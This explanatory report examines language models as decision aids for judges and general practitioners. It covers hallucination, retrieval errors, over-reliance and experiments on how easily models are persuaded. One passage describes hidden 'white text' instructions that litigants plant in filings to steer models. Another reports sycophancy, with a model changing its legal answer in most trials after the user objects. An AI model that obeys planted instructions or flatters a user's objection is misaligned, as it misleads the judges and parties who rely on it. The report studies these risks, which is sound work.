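# Language models as decision aids for judges and general practitioners

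## What judges and general practitioners decide, and what a language model can do for them

A language model is a computer system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Judges and general practitioners (GPs), the doctors whom patients see first for any complaint, now use language models to look things up, summarise documents, draft letters and rulings, and check their own conclusions. Used this way, the model is a decision aid, a tool that informs, drafts or checks a decision that a named person still makes and answers for. Engineers and lawyers say there is a "human in the loop" when that person must review or make the decision before it takes effect. How much the person then decides depends partly on the tool and partly on the job, especially how much time the job leaves for checking.

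### Short cases and one signature

Nearly all of Wisconsin's trial judges and court commissioners (appointed officers who take many of the routine hearings) logged their working time for four weeks in the autumn of 2025 for the National Center for State Courts' *Wisconsin Judicial Needs Assessment Study* (2026). The state has the equivalent of 348 full-time judges and commissioners, who receive about 702,000 new cases a year, or roughly 2,000 each. More than half of these cases are forfeitures, which are minor offences, such as most traffic tickets, that carry a money penalty and no jail. Another 15% are uncontested small claims, and about 6% are felonies. But a circuit judge has authority over every type of case, and the study's 26 categories include serious felonies, divorce, guardianship and the termination of parental rights.

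Filings have fallen in some categories, but the time each case takes has risen in nearly all of them. The Center attributes this to more motions, more digital evidence and more people appearing without a lawyer. Most of the judges and commissioners who answered its survey said they usually had enough time, but many said this often meant working past normal hours. The time for a single case can still be short. The *Orleans Weighted Caseload Computation 2025 filings* (2026), a staffing calculation for courts in New Orleans, allots 46,500 minutes of judge time to 930 juvenile delinquency cases, including traffic citations, or 50 minutes a case.

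A GP's cases are even shorter. AAP's *Why the job of a local GP has become more complicated* reports that Australian appointments averaged 19.7 minutes in 2025, based on a survey of almost 2,500 GPs. The RACGP (2025), the Australian GPs' college, put the increase since 2022 at 11%. In England, general practice handled about 33.8 million consultations in May 2026, according to *Key general practice statistics for England* (2026) by the RCGP, the British GPs' college. GPs themselves took about 15.1 million of these, and 45% of the total took place on the day of booking. The RCGP also found that 73% of the GPs it surveyed in 2025 thought excessive workload was compromising patient safety. The college campaigns for more doctors and so has an interest in publishing that figure, but Swiss figures also suggest that doctors are under strain. *Ärztinnen und Ärzte in der Grundversorgung* (Dorn, 2026),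 a report on primary-care doctors, found that half of the Swiss respondents felt very or extremely stressed, up from three in ten in 2015. The doctors estimated that mental-health needs lay behind nearly half of the problems they treated.

Judges and general practitioners (GPs) are both generalists who must work fast on incomplete facts. A GP has the patient's account and perhaps an old blood test, while a judge has whatever the parties chose to file. In both jobs, one person signs the final decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name, whatever tools they used.

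### Where the two jobs differ

Doctors often find out whether they were right. If a GP wrongly decides that a child's fever is viral, the child usually gets worse and comes back or ends up in hospital. A judge who believes the wrong witness may never find out. The losing side can challenge the judge's reasons on appeal, but appeal courts look mainly for errors of law. Researchers can therefore score advice about a diagnosis much more easily than advice about a verdict.

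*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, splits the decision to send a patient to hospital into the probability that the patient needs emergency care and a value judgement about how many needless referrals are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. The probability can be checked against later events, but the value judgement cannot, and doctors disagree about it. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers gave value-laden cases to a panel of physicians and to 12 models and measured how evenly the answers split, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even division. The physicians' median was 0.855, about what a 72-to-28 split would give. Each model answered each case ten times, and for 11 of the 12 the median was 0. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the doctors. A GP who asks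 a model twice and gets the same recommendation therefore learns nothing about whether colleagues would agree.

The other large difference is that a judge usually hears from opposing sides. In most contested cases, each side has a motive to look up the other's authorities and expose the bad ones. In a consultation, the patient mostly wants what the doctor wants and can seldom judge the advice, so nobody has the task of objecting. But the parties in a court case can check only what they put before the judge. If the judge does some research alone after the hearing, no one tests it until the judgment is issued. Opposing parties also create a risk that general practitioners rarely face. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns of "white text", which is instructions that a party hides in a document in white lettering, invisible to a human reader, to steer any model that processes the file.

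### How a language model produces an answer

During training, software repeatedly takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, computes a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then refine the model, in a stage called post-training, so that it answers questions helpfully. When a user types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

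The model does not look anything up during that procedure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells its judges that a chatbot gives the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. Legal citations have a regular format (two names, a year, an abbreviation, a page), so a model can easily produce a false one that is correctly formatted. The general term for a plausible falsehood from a model is a hallucination. A fabricated citation presents a nonexistent case, statute or study as real.

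Some hallucination follows from the statistics of training. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model whose probabilities fit its training text well must, after the initial training, get wrong some arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. The error rate is tied to the share of such facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. This does not make fabricated citations inevitable, because published works and leading cases usually appear many times in the training text, though an obscure tribunal ruling may not.

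Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of how developers grade them. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right, and a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed use this all-or-nothing grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The average score for answering becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points, which is probably closer to how seriously a court or a surgery would treat a mistake.

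The usual engineering response is retrieval-augmented generation, a method that first searches a document collection and then has the model answer from the passages found. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe three stages:

1. Someone chooses the documents, say clinical guidelines, and software cuts them into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
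2. The system converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers lie closest, and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model writes its answer from the question and the passages together.

Search gives the user recent material and something to check the answer against, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. They add that search does not eliminate hallucination, because models are still rewarded for guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

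Each stage can fail. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions and found that only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant. The models often cited the irrelevant ones, and the share of factually sound answers fell by up to 6% compared with the same model without retrieval. The models were GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, both much less capable than today's, and filtering out bad passages and rewording the search recovered much of the loss. Newer models still have the problem. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight legal systems, combining two search methods with four models, on European data-protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. On data protection, GPT-5 made such a claim in 20%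 of answers with one search method and 36% with the other, so the choice of search method mattered about as much as the choice of model.

Most of the faulty answers in that test contained only one unsupported claim, but GPT-5's longer answers averaged 18 claims each, and a busy reader has to find the unsupported one among them. The search is slower because unsupported claims are not always false. In the set of questions that legal experts wrote by hand, answers were poor when the question contained a mistaken assumption, which a litigant without a lawyer might easily pass on to a judge. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found hallucinations in a third of the answers from Westlaw's commercial research tool, although that result is now more than two years old.

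### Five kinds of help

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and counted 17 distinct roles for the model, including knowledge checker, second opinion and source of counterarguments. Most of the help a model can give judges and GPs falls into five kinds, which the table lists from the furthest from the decision to the closest.

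| Kind of help | In court | In the surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Locating appeal rulings on when a landlord may keep a deposit | Locating the current guideline on a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys |
| Summarising | Turning several hundred pages of filings into a timeline | Turning ten years of hospital letters into one page |
| Drafting | Writing the background section of a judgment | Writing a referral letter from consultation notes |
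| Proposing an outcome | Suggesting whether to grant an adjournment, or a range for a sentence | Ranking likely diagnoses and suggesting an urgent referral |
| Criticising the person's own draft | Listing the losing side's arguments that a draft judgment leaves unanswered | Pointing out a diagnosis that the GP's plan has not excluded |

Tasks further from the decision are not reliably safer to give to a language model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarising as a potentially useful task but advises against using these tools for legal research, except as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct, because a judge cannot verify unfamiliar law just by reading the answer. Summaries are also risky because the reader cannot tell from a summary what it left out. The same guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents anyway, and those who do lose much of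 the time a summary would save.

The rows also differ in how much confidential information they require. A judge can look for sources with a general question, but the other four kinds of help usually need the file itself. The guidance forbids entering private information into a public chatbot. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* notes that judges in England and Wales have a private tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

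A person who wants a model to criticise a view, rather than propose one, has to reach that view first. Sylvie Delacroix, writing for King's College London, describes a real GP she calls Emily, who felt on her way home that she had overlooked something in a difficult consultation. Emily didn't want to bother her busy colleagues, so she talked it through with ChatGPT, worked out why she was uneasy, and felt more confident afterwards. The account doesn't establish whether she had in fact missed anything. Delacroix sees a parallel in the interpretive uncertainty that judges face. She also argues for a form of participatory design, in which the people who will use a tool or be affected by it help to design it and have some power over the result. Chappidi and colleagues warn that a model given the person's opinion along with the case may slant its answer towards that opinion, so that the second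 opinion confirms the first for no good reason.

Researchers have already tried these tools with working professionals. For example, they have tried JudgeGPT in courts and AI Consult with clinical officers in Kenya, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that GPs do elsewhere.

### Following advice and ignoring it

Whatever the kind of help, advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or not.

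| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Good use of the tool | Under-reliance, if the person's own judgement is wrong |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the person's own judgement would have been right | Good use of the person's own judgement |

Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance only if the person would have been right without it, since someone who would have been wrong anyway loses nothing by following it. In a hypothetical example, a GP working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and a tool gets 90 right, but the GP would have avoided eight of the tool's ten errors. If she always follows the tool, she gets 90 right, with eight cases of over-reliance. If she always ignores it, she stays at 80, with 18 cases of under-reliance. If she could always tell good advice from bad, she would reach 98. A study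 that reports only the rise from 80 to 90 leaves out the eight patients whom the tool made worse off.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It is one cause of over-reliance, but people who check carefully can also accept a wrong answer because it is persuasive. The term also covers failing to notice a problem because the tool missed it. For example, a program that screens prescriptions might raise no alert about a dangerous combination of drugs, leading a GP to assume the combination is safe. This case belongs in the over-reliance cell if she would have caught the problem unaided, even though the program gave no explicit advice.

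To fill in the table, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. They can measure this with vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients or litigants, by asking for an answer before and after showing the advice. In a working clinic, they more often run a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, to the tool or to usual practice. Such a trial can show whether patients did better overall, but normally not which of the clinicians' errors came from the tool.

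The table also treats a person's unaided judgement as fixed. If months of working with a tool weaken that judgement (deskilling), some cases will leave the over-reliance cell because the doctor or judge would now have been wrong without the tool too. Measured over-reliance would then fall even though the number of bad decisions stayed the same.

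## Arguments for and against assistance

A language model that causes some errors may still be worth using if judges and general practitioners make more errors without it. The case for assistance therefore starts with how well they perform unaided.

### Delay, luck and the limits of one person's knowledge

One argument for assistance is that it could save time. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) cites a 2020 backlog of more than 80 million court cases in Brazil. Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, points out that the right to a fair trial includes a hearing without unreasonable delay. About a third of the world's prisoners are in pretrial detention. In Nigeria, a non-governmental organisation called Citizens' Gavel is trying to cut the time between arrest and release from months to days by giving prosecutors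 a quick AI-generated opinion on whether they can let someone go. In general practice, the equivalent complaint is that appointments are short. GPs who spend less of an appointment on letters and records have more time for the patient.

Satterthwaite replies that much of the time saved may be an illusion. VICTOR, a program that Brazil's Supreme Court uses to sort appeals, does in seconds a check that takes a person 44 minutes on average. A judge who repeats the check to make sure saves no time. She calls this "the myth of verification". Her point holds for some tasks but not all, because checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. A judge can confirm in a few minutes that a cited case exists and supports the claim, but can't confirm as quickly that a summary left nothing out.

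The second complaint is that outcomes depend on luck, since two tenants with the same lease and the same arrears can get different results from different judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises experiments that Eric Posner, a legal scholar, described in an April 2026 lecture. In a war-crimes case, human judges were slightly swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was, but the models were not. Asked which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

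Posner doubts that applying rules rigidly is a virtue. Law students do the same, he said, and he asked whether anyone would want them as judges. His objection holds only if judges depart from the rules for reasons that ought to count, and it is not obvious that a defendant's likeability is such a reason. A better objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. When judges err in different directions, some litigants still get the right result, but a shared model can repeat one mistake in every courtroom. A repeated mistake is at least easier to find and correct. Consistency also doesn't mean that a question has one right answer, as the models' uniform answers to value-laden medical cases showed.

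The consistency argument also conflicts with the promise that the judge still decides. An advisory tool can make decisions more alike only to the extent that judges follow it. Satterthwaite describes Chinese courts where AI tools compare judges' decisions with the software's output in the name of standardisation, which gives judges a reason to conform.

A third argument for assistance is that no judge or GP can remember every rule or guideline, and a model can at least point to one that they had forgotten or never knew. But the model helps most where the person knows least, which is also where they are least able to notice its errors. This is less of a problem when the model points to a source that the person can read and understand than when it gives only an answer.

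Finally, a model can act as a second reader and catch slips, which colleagues are often too busy to do. Satterthwaite mentions Project Mehfooz in Pakistan, which is developing AI agents to help judges resist patriarchal assumptions in domestic-violence cases. But a second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human-rights cases, found that models grading legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained human graders. The models also graded too generously on proportionality, the step at which a court weighs a restriction on someone's rights against its purpose. A judge who is careless at that step could therefore get false reassurance from two models.

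### The right to be heard

The oldest legal objection to such assistance is that whoever decides a case must hear the parties. This principle, *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), is part of natural justice. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) lists what it usually includes in administrative law: presenting one's case, questioning opposing witnesses, having a representative, and receiving a reasoned decision that deals with one's arguments. The decision must also rest only on material that the parties had a chance to answer.

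The principle that parties must be heard has two justifications. The modern one is that fairness requires a hearing, whatever its effect on the result. The classical one is that a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to be right. Anyone who relies only on the classical justification should be willing to accept a machine that considers all the arguments and decides well. On the modern view, it can also matter who hears the arguments.

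Either way, as Suttle and Lillis argue, listening is not enough. The decision-maker must be open to persuasion by each side, because a judge whose mind is already made up cannot give a fair hearing. But the judge also has to form an independent view. Someone who always agrees with the last argument, or with the more skilful advocate, is as bad a judge as someone who never changes her mind. This balance matters most in hard cases, where the law does not fully determine the result and either answer may be logically defensible. Society appoints a particular person to use her own judgement in such cases. (All the models that Suttle and Lillis tested were swayed to some degree by which advocate had written the arguments.)

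Several writers conclude that people have a right to a human judge. Satterthwaite derives this right from the right to an independent and impartial tribunal and extends it to small claims, since a claimant may depend heavily on a modest sum. She quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held in 2025 that legitimacy comes from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". *AI in the Courtroom* bases a similar conclusion on human dignity, which it uses to interpret the fair-trial article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Stuff's *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026) argues that, even in routine litigation, adjudication is a process of hearing and weighing competing accounts as well as a way to reach a result.

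These are mainly arguments against replacing judges, and a judge who uses a decision aid still hears the parties. But the right to be heard also limits how she can use the aid. If she reads a model's summary instead of a party's submissions, she will miss any argument the summary omits. If she asks a chatbot about the case after the hearing, the answer may include a point that neither side had a chance to contest. And if she sees a proposed outcome before the hearing, she may be harder to persuade. She can address these problems and still make some use of the tool by reading the submissions, showing the parties any new point and inviting comments, and asking for a model's view only after hearing both sides.

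### Reasons of the judge's own

Courts must also explain their decisions. Turbék, an independent expert on AI regulation, recommends that the reasoning in every judgment be the judge's own intellectual work. Kralik (2026), a retired judge, accepts AI as a tool in *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, but insists that judges personally read the key papers, assess credibility, and reason through and write the essential parts of their judgments.

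One argument against assistance is that a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the supplier of one model charged for a substantial amount of reasoning that users never saw, so a fluent explanation did not guarantee that the stated reasons had produced the result.

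Human judges, too, may have motives that their stated reasons don't reveal. Posner calls the formal reasoning in published opinions the "official story" of law, which can differ from how judges actually decide. If hidden motives disqualify a model, it is fair to ask why they do not disqualify a judge. Part of the answer is that a judge is still constrained by having to give reasons. If she cannot find a lawful justification for the result she wants, she has to change the result, and she can expect lawyers to hold her to her reasoning in the next case.

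Judges in many courts already sign text that clerks drafted, so the order of work matters more than who writes the text. If a judge decides a case, tells a model why, and corrects its draft, the reasons are hers. If the model instead gives her an outcome with reasons attached, she is left to check whether the argument holds together. In a hard case, competent arguments for both sides would pass that check. Satterthwaite also reports UNESCO's concern that judges may start writing to justify their departures from the system's answer instead of to explain their decisions. Disagreeing with the system would then take more work than agreeing with it.

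### Who supplies the tool

Judges exercise public power, but companies usually build the models. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the responsible German ministry says the constitution reserves judicial power for judges, so a human must make the final decision and answer for it. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, cites the constitutional rule that nobody may be denied their "lawful judge", which lawyers traditionally understand to mean a natural person. In California, a writer in the Daily Journal relies on statutes under which judges "hear" cases and have a "duty" to decide them, but concedes the law settles the matter only "for now".

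Such provisions rule out replacing a judge with a machine, but they offer less guidance on tools that a judge uses. Satterthwaite's worry extends to these tools, because suppliers may keep the details of training secret, courts may come to depend on one company, and a government that wants compliant judges may try to influence the software. She recommends that judges themselves decide which tools to adopt.

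A judge cannot see the training choices that led a model to stress one argument and play down another. This makes a model different from the commercial publishers and legal databases that courts have relied on for decades, because a judge can read the ruling that a database finds and disagree with the publisher's headnote. Running the model on the court's own computers protects confidential files and reduces dependence on the supplier, but it doesn't undo the training choices.

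### What a GP knows but does not type

The argument from tacit knowledge is that professionals act on much that they have noticed but not written down, some of which they could not easily put into words. For example, a GP seeing a patient about a sore knee may notice that he has lost weight since the spring and lets his wife answer for him. If none of this is in the record yet, a model that works from the record may give good advice about the knee but miss the reason to worry. Delacroix, in her piece for King's College London, says that research on how people use computers has concentrated on deliberate reasoning and neglected the intuitive side of professional judgement.

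A GP can tell a chatbot what she noticed, and it can sometimes help her put an intuition into words, as it did for Emily. Delacroix attributes the success of that conversation to how the system communicated uncertainty. A more confident answer might have ended Emily's doubts too early. An intuition can also be a prejudice, in which case an adviser that doesn't share it is useful. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason for the GP to examine the patient before consulting the model, but only weak support for never consulting it.

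Patients' preferences raise a similar difficulty. Some patients would take a daily tablet to reduce a small risk, and others would rather not. A model's recommendation to take the tablet depends on a judgement that the benefit is worth it, usually without stating that patients may disagree. Doctors also make this judgement for patients, and a tool could remind them to ask what the patient prefers. It would help if the tool gave the size of the risk and left the patient and the GP to decide whether the tablet is worth taking.

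The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. A GP is responsible for the referral she signs, but she may have consulted the model because she didn't know the answer, and she has little time to check it. Doctors already rely on blood tests they cannot repeat themselves, but the laboratory measures the error rate of each test and is responsible for its own report. A GP who asks a general chatbot an unusual question has no such error rate, and probably nobody to share the blame with. The objection would be much weaker if suppliers and health services measured errors on the questions GPs actually ask and accepted part of the liability.

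### "The human remains in charge"

The most common reassurance about decision aids is that a person still decides. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, writes that ultimate responsibility will always remain with the flesh-and-blood judge. People often go on to infer that the risk is small:

1. A named person reviews each output before it takes effect.
2. That person is free to reject it.
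3. Therefore wrong outputs will seldom do harm.

The conclusion follows only if the person usually recognises when an output is wrong and acts accordingly. That is a claim about how people behave, and a rule about who is responsible can't make it true.

Whether a tool reduces a judge's errors depends on how much of its bad advice she catches. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases, and that the judge would get 5 of those 100 cases wrong on her own. Suppose too that she accepts all the good advice and decides correctly whenever she spots bad advice. She then has to catch half of the bad advice to do as well as she would alone. If she catches only 30%, she makes 7 errors instead of 5. If she also rejects some good advice, she has to catch more of the bad advice to break even.

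Defenders can answer that responsibility gives people a motive to check, but it does not give them the time or knowledge to do so. Some errors are also not visible in the output. Satterthwaite notes that a summary which plays down a piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, so a tool that supposedly only assists can shape the decision. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines what it means under EU law to make judges who review each output responsible for overseeing the system. If they cannot detect its errors in practice, making them responsible identifies someone to blame but does little to reduce the risk.

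The reassurance of human review may also lead a court to buy a less accurate tool than it otherwise would.

### "Follow whoever is more accurate"

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same worry. If the model is right more often than the person, they argue, the person should stop interfering and follow it. This requires four assumptions:

1. Each case has a right answer that we can establish independently of who decides.
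2. The model finds that answer more often than the person does, in cases like this one.
3. The person cannot tell in which cases the model is wrong.
4. Nothing matters except getting the right answer.

Diagnosis often satisfies the first assumption, since a scan or the course of the illness usually shows which judgement was right. The third is more doubtful. In the earlier hypothetical example, the GP and the tool together could do better than either alone if she knew when to overrule it. She might recognise such a case from a sign the model did not account for, such as the weight loss she noticed. But doctors may overestimate their ability to spot exceptions, and then each confident override makes the results worse.

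The phrase "in cases like this one" in the second assumption matters because an average can hide a group of cases where the model does badly. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found that its model tended to default to the majority outcome. If a court finds a violation of free speech in 80 of every 100 cases, a model that always answers "violation" will be 80% accurate but wrong in every case where the restriction was justified.

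In law the first assumption often fails. Easy legal questions have right answers, and Posner's experiment on governing law seems to have used one. Suttle and Lillis identified hard questions by looking for appeals in which at least one judge dissented. The judges in such a case are all competent and have read the same papers, but they disagree, and no later event will show which of them was right. Calling a model "more accurate" here can only mean that it agrees more often with somebody, perhaps the majority or earlier courts, and the dispute is partly about whether they were right.

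Supporters of AI judging can cite decent evidence against the old claim that machines cannot notice which features of a new case matter. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which some models, asked whether someone had broken a rule, responded to both its wording and its purpose much as people did. The study concludes that the absence of a human touch need not make such judgements worse. However, it doesn't show that a model is right when competent people disagree.

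Medicine also has questions without an agreed answer, such as how much discomfort is worth accepting for a longer life, but the patient can usually settle them. In court, the two parties want opposite things and neither can decide for both, so someone with public authority has to.

The last assumption is also weaker in law. A patient mostly wants the right treatment, while a litigant is owed a hearing and reasons as well as a correct result. The parties can agree to give up some of this, and Posner thinks AI may spread first in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform. For close calls, though, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

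### Questions for evidence

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that argument alone cannot supply:

- How often are models wrong on realistic legal and medical cases, and do their errors cluster in particular kinds of case?
- Does a model change its answer because an argument is better, or merely because it is better written?
- How much wrong advice do judges and GPs catch, and how much right advice do they reject?
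- Can a different way of presenting advice improve both figures?
- How much time is left over once people have checked the output properly?
- Do patients get healthier, and do courts decide sooner without deciding worse?
- Do litigants and patients still feel that someone listened to them?
- Do professionals lose the ability to work without the tool, and with it the ability to check it?

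## Tests of language models working alone on legal and medical cases

The simplest way to find out how often a model is wrong is to give it cases and mark its answers. No judge or doctor takes part, so researchers can run thousands of trials and repeat each one with a single detail changed. These tests measure the model's advice before anyone has followed or ignored it. Nearly all the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since appeared, so the kinds of error are more informative than the exact scores.

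### Two experiments first run on judges

Posner's finding that models apply rules more faithfully than judges comes from repeating two experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave each judge 55 minutes to decide one of four slightly altered versions of a real war-crimes appeal. The versions differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than precedent. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, found that 91 elite US law students followed precedent and not sympathy.

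Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press article, the model followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* describes how they then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

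Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", so they do not count this result in the model's favour. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this view, which reflects the same doubt about rigid rule-following that Posner raised in his lecture. This experiment can't show whether the view is right, because the only reason it included for departing from the precedent was the defendant's likeability.

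The judges may also have followed the law more closely than it appears. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have read it correctly. The 31 judges were also split across four versions of the case, leaving only about eight in each group.

In the second, larger experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. The case was set in a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. One court used an older rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident. The other used a modern standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. *Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up to *Judge AI*, repeats the experiment with GPT-5, released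 in August 2025, and reports that GPT-5 followed the law every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

The judges' score of 52% is about what random guessing between two states would give, but a shared habit could also produce it, so the score alone doesn't show whether they were guessing. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, found that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older rule instead. Suppose the rule and the standard point to different states, half the judges have to apply each, and all of them apply the rule. Half would be right, for a score of 50%, although every judge had reasoned in the same way. The real results were messier than this example, and even decisions under the rule were less predictable than the researchers expected.

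In the larger experiment, Klerman and Spamann found some bias towards plaintiffs but no effect of sympathy. The evidence that sympathy sways judges, which made the contrast with GPT-4o so striking, therefore comes from the smaller experiment.

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but it concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. It leaves open whether a model that never departs from the law is a better or worse judge. The perfect score also calls for some caution. Klerman and Spamann published their study about three years before GPT-5 came out, so the model's training text may have included the case or a discussion of it.

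### What a better advocate can do

Suttle and Lillis tested how easily models are persuaded, using 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Such appeals lack an answer that most lawyers would accept, unlike the technical question of choice of law. Four models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty set-ups of the same or other models then acted as judges, where a set-up is a model with particular settings, such as how much reasoning it does before answering. Each judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and had to name the winner. The experiment produced 24,000 decisions, all from models released in 2025.

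The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. A judge model that ignored the arguments would therefore side with each advocate about half the time, whatever it thought of the cases. They measured persuadability as the distance from that even split:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the total number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. The average value of *p* over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of trials on average. When the advocates were most unequal, the stronger one won between 63% and 90% of trials, depending on the judge model.

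The table gives results for five of the set-ups. The second column is for the most unequal pair of advocates. The third shows how often the winner changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. For the last two columns, they first asked the model for a decision without showing it any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result, either in a new conversation or as a reply to its first answer.

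| Judge model (release) | Stronger advocate wins | Winner changes with order | Switches, fresh conversation | Switches, reply to own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025)* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning (November 2025) | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning (September 2025) | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning (August 2025) | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
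| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning (August 2025) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*The last three columns are for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026).

A low figure in the second column may not indicate independent judgment, as the bottom row shows. GPT-5-nano, a small model, was the least persuadable of all 20 set-ups when given both sides. Yet swapping the order of the arguments changed its decision in 58% of trials, and a judge who tossed a coin each time would change in about 50%. When given only one argument, it was usually persuaded. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it resisted the better advocate mainly because it could not tell which argument was better.

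For the best models, the effect of order may be smaller than it looks. Suttle and Lillis compare the changes with how consistently each model answered when it was given no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time and departed from it 8% of the time. Each test of order compares two runs, and either can depart from the usual answer, so ordinary variation at that rate would make between 8% and 15% of pairs disagree. The 11% in the table falls within that range. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 3% to 6%, well below the 18% of pairs that disagreed, so order probably did affect its answers.

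The last column matters most to a judge who uses a chatbot as a sounding board. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it received the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but in 55% when the argument followed its own answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which developers can instil when they train a model to be helpful. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often in a continuing conversation than in a fresh one. If a model agrees with a judge after she objects to its view, its agreement may therefore reflect which model she is using rather than the merit of her objection.

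The researchers also tried to separate the effect of legal content from that of style. They had an advocate model argue against itself, giving only one side a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, so content had some effect. But the gains were small, and only one of the eight was statistically significant on its own. Style could therefore still explain much of the stronger advocates' success.

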